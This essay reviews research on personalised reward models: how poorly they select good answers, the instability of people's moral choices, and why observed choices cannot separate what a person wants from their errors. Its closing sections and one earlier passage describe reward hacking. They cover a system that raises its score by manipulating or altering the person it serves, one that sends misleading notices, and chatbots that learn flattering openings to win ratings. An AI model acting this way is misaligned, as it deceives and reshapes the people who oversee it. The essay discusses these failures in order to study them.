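Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, tested choosing from a set of answers on nine datasets that include text each user wrote. They compared general reward models with an ideal selector that always picks the answer closest to the user's own text. With 64 answers to choose from, the best of four reward models captured at most 23% of the possible gain, and less than 12% on eight of the datasets. For long answers to questions, the best reward model never did better than picking an answer at random. Good answers were available,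 but the reward models mostly failed to pick them, even with information about the user in the prompt.

### Reward models and human ratings

These studies mostly use criteria or word overlap in place of the user's judgement. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used human ratings instead. They took facts about real users from their conversations with chatbots, and had five language models answer new prompts with and without the relevant facts. Three annotators then rated which answer they preferred. The annotators considered 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the general ones.

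Reward models trained on these ratings reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with them, close to the average correlation of 0.325 between two annotators. Disagreement between the annotators doesn't fully explain the low result, because at that level of agreement a perfect predictor of what the raters have in common would correlate at about 0.77 with the average of three raters. The annotators were also judging on behalf of strangers, so the figure doesn't show how well a reward model could learn one user's own preferences. Zhang and colleagues accept that ideally the users themselves should do the rating.

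The study also found that several of the language models gave higher ratings to answers that openly mentioned a fact about the user, for instance by starting "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators showed almost no such preference. A chatbot trained to get high ratings from one of those models would probably learn to add such openings whether or not they helped.

### Whether accuracy predicts the results of training

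Research on general reward models gives mixed evidence that higher agreement with human judgements produces better chatbots. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a chatbot trained with a reward model that agreed with human judgements 75.6% of the time averaged 38.2 on four benchmarks, and one trained with a reward model that agreed 81.2% of the time averaged 40.9. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that low scores on its benchmark roughly predicted poor training results, but that reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which reward models of similar accuracy produced chatbots of very different quality.

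Some of this inconsistency comes from testing reward models on different questions from those used in training. *RewardBench 2* reports that results dropped sharply when the questions used to train the reward model differed from those used to train the chatbot. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on that benchmark was negatively correlated with the improvement from training, while accuracy on questions from the training set predicted the improvement considerably better. For the forum, this would mean testing the model on notices drafted by the chatbot the forum will use, since a good score on users' comments may not carry over to those notices.

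Accuracy also doesn't measure why a reward model preferred an answer. *R-Align* (2026) compared reward models that explain their verdicts. On one benchmark, their accuracy correlated at 0.37 with the quality of the chatbots trained with them, while a score that also checked the explanations correlated at 0.95. The models' accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much, but the second score still distinguished between the models.

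### Limiting the search

Developers can reduce the damage by searching less. In the notices example, choosing from five drafts gives her better notices than choosing from 100. The results of Ma and colleagues fit this pattern. With every reward model, choosing the best of 16 answers improved on the untrained chatbot in every subject area. With four of the six reward models, reinforcement learning made the chatbot worse in at least one area. They ran it without the usual penalty for moving away from the original chatbot.

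Stopping a chatbot's training at the right time matters as much as the choice of reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared a language model trained to judge answers with the same model before that training. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the chatbot that learned from the trained judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that the untrained judge's chatbot had at that point. When the judges gave only a verdict, the trained judge's chatbot stayed ahead throughout.

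A system can also search many drafts without always choosing the one with the highest score. If the forum generates 100 drafts and sends one at random from the ten with the highest predictions, the chance of sending an overrated draft falls from 87% to 20%, and the average rating the moderator would give rises from 2.7 to almost 6. Huang and colleagues developed a more refined rule of this kind, which chooses at random among high-scoring answers and limits how much it can raise the probability of any one answer. They proved that the rule's guarantee does not get worse as the number of generated answers grows.

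They tested the cautious rule on school mathematics problems, with 8,192 answers to each. With the weakest of four reward models, taking the top score lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the cautious rule left it about the same. With the strongest, taking the top score raised accuracy by 13.1%, and the cautious rule raised it by slightly less, 12.4%. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) likewise proves that a well-chosen cautious rule beats taking the top score in a simplified model where an answer's quality is a weighted sum of normally distributed features.

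### Asking the person again

To decide how far to search, one needs to know what the person thinks of the options the system chooses. A random test is an inefficient way to find out. A random sample of sixty drafts would have a 30% chance of including none of the overrated ones. If the moderator instead rated ten notices that the system had chosen, each from a set of 100 drafts, about nine would be overrated. Comparing her ratings with the predictions would reveal the problem.

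Her new ratings can also go into the model's training data. Removing one error can bring another to the top, so the researcher may have to repeat the check after each update. The survey of reward modelling for reasoning recommends updating reward models during training for this reason. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a related approach of selecting the comparisons that would be most informative for people to judge.

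Ma, Zhang and Zhao provide indirect evidence that this kind of data helps. They trained a small model to choose among a chatbot's answers, using 64 answers per question from that same chatbot, each labelled by its overlap with the user's own text. Unlike the general reward models, it kept improving as the set of answers grew. Its choices also scored best on a second measure of overlap that it had not trained on. But the labels came from text the users had already written, and nobody asked the users what they thought of the chosen answers.

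### Leaving uncertain cases to the person

The system can also abstain when the model is unsure and pass the decision to the moderator. If this caught three quarters of the overrated drafts, 0.5% of drafts would still be overrated without warning. The chance that a set of 100 drafts contains at least one of these would fall from 87% to 39%. For a set of ten, it would be 5%. Abstention therefore works much better when the system searches only a small number of drafts.

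The evidence for it is mostly indirect and comes from the cautious selection rules and from ensembles, groups of models trained separately on the same task. Disagreement within an ensemble is a common sign of uncertainty. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray*, ensembles make reward models more robust to new kinds of case but leave some exploitable errors in place. Models trained on the same data can share a mistake. For example, five models trained on the moderator's verdicts from the old boards might all confidently predict that she would remove a quoted insult, because none of them had seen one that she kept.

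## Changed minds, mistakes and values: which judgement a prediction should match

When a system passes a doubtful case to the moderator, it gets the verdict she gives that day. She might judge the same case differently a week later, and the researcher would then have to decide which verdict the model should have predicted. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Moral Change or Noise?*, using choices about which of two patients should get a kidney.

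### Kidney choices that change within days

Each participant chose between imaginary patients who differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. There were five sessions, about two days apart, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The results cover 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

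For each repeated pair, the researchers calculated

response stability = (times the person chose their more frequent choice) / (times they saw the pair)

People departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. These figures probably understate how inconsistent people are, because the "usual" answer is whichever one they gave more often. Someone who tossed a coin each of the six times a pair was shown would appear to give their usual answer 66% of the time on average, although the true figure is 50%.

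Stability was lower for people who weighed many features and for pairs that seemed close, judging by the person's other choices. Keswani and colleagues infer that the changes are more than random noise. But random noise around fixed priorities would also affect close cases most, even if nobody changed their mind. Under the logistic formula, someone whose priorities favour one patient by 2 units chooses that patient 88% of the time, but only 62% of the time if the difference is half a unit.

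The second measure, model stability, uses all 60 answers. The researchers fitted a separate logistic regression to each person's answers in each session, used the regressions to predict answers for 10,000 random pairs, and corrected their agreement for chance as kappa does. A person's regressions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation with time was weak (−0.12).

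*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a smaller forerunner, suggests caution about this measure. It analysed kidney-allocation choices by 19 people in one study and 52 in another, over as many as ten sessions in two weeks. In the larger study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on uncontroversial pairs and about 86% to 88% of the time on controversial ones. Models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs. The researchers also simulated a judge who applied the same rules in the same order every time, and models fitted to this judge's answers agreed on only 88.6%. So more than half of the apparent instability arises even when the judge never changes, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. The other nine percentage points could reflect shifting priorities, ordinary slips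 or both.

Unstable people were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 participants who were below the median on both measures with the 147 who were above it on both. Neural networks trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, but this model made more errors than the individual networks in every group. Because noise limits how well any model can do, these gaps do not show that the models learned less about the unstable people.

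When the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, its error rate for the unstable group also rose with the number of comparisons since training. The rise was significant in three of four tests and just short of significance in the fourth. Increases were smaller for other participants. Constant noise would cause as many errors early as late, so something about the unstable group's choices was probably changing over time.

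### Temporary deviations and lasting changes

The participants with the most stable answers relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been tired and taking a shortcut, or may have worked out what they cared about by making the choices. A developer would want to ignore the shift if it came from fatigue and follow it if the person had reached a better-considered view. But the choices look the same either way, and an agreement score counts a mismatch as an error whatever caused it.

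Boerstler and colleagues raise another possibility, that a person is indifferent between two patients and picks one on Monday and the other on Thursday without changing how they decide. In that case neither answer is a mistake, and the most accurate prediction would be "either". A test can detect indifference only if it offers that option, and most tests force a choice.

The order of repeated verdicts can at least separate temporary deviations from lasting changes. Suppose the moderator judges a comment once a month for five months and says "keep" three times and "remove" twice. If the two removals are random slips, all ten possible orders are equally likely, so a switch from "keep" to "remove" after the third month has a one in ten chance. Independent slips would produce the same switch on four similar comments only once in 10,000 times.

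Sociologists have applied the same reasoning to opinions over several years. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used 183 questions that the General Social Survey had put to the same people three times, about two years apart. They compared two accounts of an answer y at time t:

settled disposition: y_t = a + U + e_t

active updating: y_t = a + ρ × y_(t−1) + U + e_t

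Here a is the average answer, U is the person's lasting tendency and e is a temporary influence. If ρ is above zero, part of any change carries over to the next answer, whereas in the settled account nothing carries over. The settled account fitted better in 71% of 536 data sets and the updating account in 16%, with the rest unclear. The results favoured the updating account in every group of respondents for only three questions, all about habits or possessions: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home.

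For most opinions, an unusual answer is more likely to be a temporary deviation than the start of a new view. This is only a default, because the method works on groups and can't identify which individuals changed. Vaisey and Kiley acknowledge that it may miss lasting change in a small number of people, and a moderator who has just had a long argument about a rule may well be one of them.

### The first, latest, most frequent or considered answer

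The choice of target can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose the moderator judges the same 60 held-out comments every month for five months. Her verdict on 48 of them never changes, and the model matches it on 40. The other 12 are jokes about people's appearance. She keeps all 12 in the first three months, then hears from a user who was mocked in such jokes and removes all 12 in the last two. After thinking it through later, she decides that only six should be removed. The model learned from her older decisions and predicts "keep" for every joke.

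| Target | Matches out of 60 | Agreement | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 52 | 87% | One round of verdicts |
| Latest answer | 40 | 67% | A new round close to when the forum will use the model |
| Most frequent answer | 52 | 87% | Several rounds, far enough apart that she forgets her answers |
| Answer after reflection | 46 | 77% | A procedure for reconsidering, chosen in advance |

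The first answer is easy to collect, and most of the studies described so far use it. It suits a researcher who wants to know how well a method can fit a person at one time. For a forum that will use the model next month, the latest answer matters more because it comes closest to the standards the person now applies, although a single recent verdict is as noisy as a single old one.

Taking the most frequent answer removes most of the noise, but if she has permanently changed her mind, three old verdicts still outnumber two new ones. Keswani and colleagues describe training methods that give recent choices more weight and others that tolerate random errors in the data. The first kind suits changes of mind and the second suits mistakes, so a developer has to know the cause of the inconsistency before choosing between them.

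The considered answer is the best candidate for what she really thinks, but it depends on how the researcher prompts her to reflect. Economists have tried prompting people to reflect on choices between gambles. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. People could reconsider choices that broke a rule they had endorsed, and many revised them to fit the rule. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, a study of 596 Cornell students, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed participants inconsistencies in their hypothetical retirement investments. Benjamin and colleagues report that reconsidered choices were on average more consistent with almost all of the rules tested.

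These results suggest that people regard some of their own choices as mistakes, though some may have revised a choice because the experimenter seemed to expect it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that Nielsen and Rehbeck's method, like an alternative that confronts people more directly, involves a kind of "education" or "preaching". To reduce this pressure, a researcher could show the moderator two similar comments that she treated differently and make "leave both as they are" as easy to choose as any revision.

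She should also reconsider comments on which she and the model agreed, because reconsidering only the mismatches can't lower agreement, however bad the model is. In the original test, the model matched 45 of her 60 verdicts. If she reconsiders only the 15 mismatches and reverses five of them, agreement rises to 50 out of 60, or 83%. If she also reconsiders the 45 matches and reverses four of those, agreement is 46 out of 60, or 77%.

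Showing her the model's prediction before she answers creates a stronger bias. Suppose she would agree with the model 75% of the time on her own, but switches to its answer in half of the cases where she would otherwise disagree. Agreement then rises to 87.5% even though the model hasn't improved. There is some evidence of such influence. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Chan and colleagues in which people's kidney judgements varied with the feedback they received and who it came from.

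The simplest protection is to hide the prediction until she has answered. If the forum plans to show predictions in daily use, the researcher can measure their influence by showing her the real prediction for some comments, a reversed prediction for others and none for the rest. If she gave way at the same rate, she would agree with a reversed prediction 62.5% of the time, compared with the 25% of the time she would choose that verdict on her own.

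### Why choices alone cannot separate wants from errors

Suppose the moderator removes insults during the day but leaves some up late at night. Most people would conclude that she wants insults gone and gets tired. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that her behaviour alone cannot justify this conclusion, even if a researcher knows what she would do in every possible situation.

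They describe a person with two parts. The reward function, R, states how much the person wants each outcome. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, bias and fatigue. The behaviour, π, is the result of applying one to the other:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. This is like having to identify two numbers from their product alone. For any set of wants, some planner would turn them into exactly the observed behaviour. All four explanations in the table therefore predict the same verdict on every comment.

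| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Insults removed at all hours | Well by day, badly when tired |
| Exactly what she does, including leaving some insults up at night | Perfectly |
| The opposite of whatever she does | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | From habit, whatever her wants |

More held-out comments would not help, because each explanation would match all of them. As noted earlier, different calculations can produce the same verdicts, so agreement cannot settle how she reaches them. Here, it also cannot settle whether the verdicts serve her aims.

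When several theories fit the data equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states it. Any explanation that reproduces her behaviour must contain enough information to describe that behaviour. The last three explanations in the table need little more, since a few extra lines of code turn a description of what she does into "she wants exactly this" or "she wants the opposite". The sensible explanation must also specify which verdicts are errors and how tiredness affects each kind of comment. A preference for short programs therefore favours the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are simple, assuming a reasonable programming language. They also argue that the sensible one is longer, but state this as a conjecture.

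Their example is a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he holds that pair. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The same call fits two opposite aims. An observer who could look at the procedure in her head, and knew which parts of it stood for what, could tell which aim she has, because she would be calculating from the cards in the first case and from Bob's manner in the second. Watching her in other games would also help in practice, but only because observers already make assumptions about how people pursue their aims.

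Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions. A common one in machine learning is that people are noisily rational, choosing an option c with a probability proportional to

e^(β × U(c))

where U(c) is how much they want the option and β is how reliably they choose what they want. With two options this gives the Bradley-Terry formula used to train reward models. It treats a person's most frequent choice as what they want and departures from it as slips. This rules out the reversed explanation, but a model trained this way on the moderator's late shifts would learn that she wants insults to stay up at night, because her error is systematic.

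Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, favour assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Her late-night lapses would then count as errors expected of a tired person, and decisions after longer thought would count as better evidence of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone can work out such an account in practice. Slow answers also need careful handling. In the kidney studies, Boerstler and colleagues found that on controversial pairs, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer on average than answers that matched it. This may be because people who found a pair hard were both slower and less consistent, but a long response time is still a poor sign of a well-considered answer.

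A researcher could also assume that the moderator is right about her own mistakes. This is attractive because it leaves the decision to her, but her assessment may change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. In every case the assumption has to come from outside the choices, and a high agreement score cannot confirm it. People often agree about what someone wants and where that person went wrong, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that humans share many of these assumptions. It is reasonable to believe that the moderator is trying to enforce her forum's rules and does it less well when tired, but the researcher should present that belief as an assumption, not as a finding from the model.

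### Values behind the verdicts

Even a verdict without errors may not fully show what a person values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference only ranks one option above another and leaves out the reasons. People construct preferences from reasons that involve concepts such as honesty, beauty or cruelty. The researchers propose modelling a decision in stages, in which the person first evaluates each option separately on every relevant value, then weighs the values against each other where possible, and then chooses.

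The moderator, for example, might judge a joke cruel, funny and relevant to a public debate, then decide that the cruelty matters most here. Her verdict is only "remove". Another moderator could reach the same verdict because he finds the joke off-topic. A model needs more than the verdict to predict what either would do with a cruel joke about a powerful politician. The researchers accept that a system could in principle infer the values from enough decisions, but warn that decisions alone may contain too little information.

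Some values may also have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may find neither better without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly better flat in one country should settle the choice, but for many people it would not. A test that forces an answer will still record a preference, and a model can get credit for predicting it.

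Her verdicts also depend on her role as moderator. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators who compare chatbot answers usually judge how well an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness, which may differ from what they would want for themselves. The moderator, too, may remove a joke that she privately enjoys because the rules forbid it. A model that predicts this removal has learned how she applies the forum's rules, but it may have learned little about her sense of humour or whether she thinks the rules are good.

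Reflection doesn't always settle which judgement a prediction should match. If a moderator changes her mind because she has learned that a phrase is a slur, her later verdict is better informed, which is a good reason to prefer it. But people's values also drift, change through deliberate effort, or adapt to bad conditions. A moderator who has read abuse for five years may have stopped noticing it, and she may stand by her new standards after careful thought. Asking which standards are better informed then can't settle whether the old or the new ones should count.

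The opposing view is that values are only stable patterns in what people choose and judge. It has a long history in economics, where "revealed preference" means that a person's choices define what they prefer. Mathematical results support this approach by showing that a single scale of utility can summarise any set of preferences that meets certain consistency rules. On this view, the scale is a convenient description of the pattern, and there is no hidden fact about what the person wants. Saying that the moderator secretly wants the opposite of everything she does would then be an odd way to describe the same behaviour.

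The simplest version of this view does not explain mistakes well. If every choice reveals a preference, someone who misreads a comment and removes it by accident must have preferred to remove it. A better version includes more of her behaviour in the pattern: what she says about her verdicts, which ones she regrets and how she revises them when she notices a conflict. The revisions Nielsen and Rehbeck observed would then be part of people's preferences.

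If this is right, agreement is more than indirect evidence about values, because a model that matched her settled judgements in every kind of case, including her second thoughts, would contain a complete description of what she values. But a model that matched 75% of her verdicts on 60 ordinary comments would capture only a small part of the pattern in her judgements, and all moderators would share much of that part.

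The broader version of the view does not fully escape the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. When her first verdict and her revision conflict, both belong to the pattern, and someone has to decide which has authority. The results of Keswani and colleagues include such a conflict. The participants with the most stable choices relied on few features but reported that many mattered to them, so their ratings of the features differed most from the weights in their choices. That difference was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the participants' rankings of the features showed no such pattern. It is unclear whether these people failed to act on things they valued or were wrong about what they valued. Defining values as patterns doesn't settle this unless someone specifies which parts of the pattern count.

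### Predicting approval and acting on it

A model can describe someone's values accurately without tending to promote them. Suppose a user who enjoys upsetting people gets a copy of the model of the moderator's judgements. He rewrites an insult until the model predicts "keep", then posts it. The forum uses the same model to find comments that she would want removed. The model's agreement with her is the same in both uses, which differ only in what people do with the predictions.

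Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly distinguish learning a user's preferences from learning how to help that user. In their account, a good assistant would sometimes leave a hard choice to the user, and would refuse to help with harming others even if it could predict that the user would approve. Predicting the user more accurately would not by itself lead an assistant to do either.

The distinction also explains why the ambiguity between wants and errors matters more for a system that acts. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the work of Armstrong and Mindermann, compares this ambiguity with two theories of physics that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory, and a system that only predicts the moderator's verdicts can likewise use any of the four explanations of her behaviour. But a system that tries to give her what she wants will remove the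 late-night insults under one explanation and leave them up under another.

A system that acts can also change the person it is supposed to serve. If a developer rewards it for agreeing with the moderator and lets it influence her, it can raise its score by making her more predictable, for example by showing her its verdicts before she gives her own. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more extreme case, in which a system can alter what a person chooses and assigns a small probability to the altered choices being what the person wanted all along. If those choices are easy enough to satisfy, altering the person can give the system a higher expected score than leaving them alone.

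A researcher could test prediction and action separately on a forum. For 100 removed comments, the system would first predict which of two notices the moderator would approve. Later, it would choose which one to send when a misleading notice would lead to fewer appeals. If it predicts her choice correctly for 95 comments but sends the notice she approves of for only 60, a better model of her would not fix the problem.
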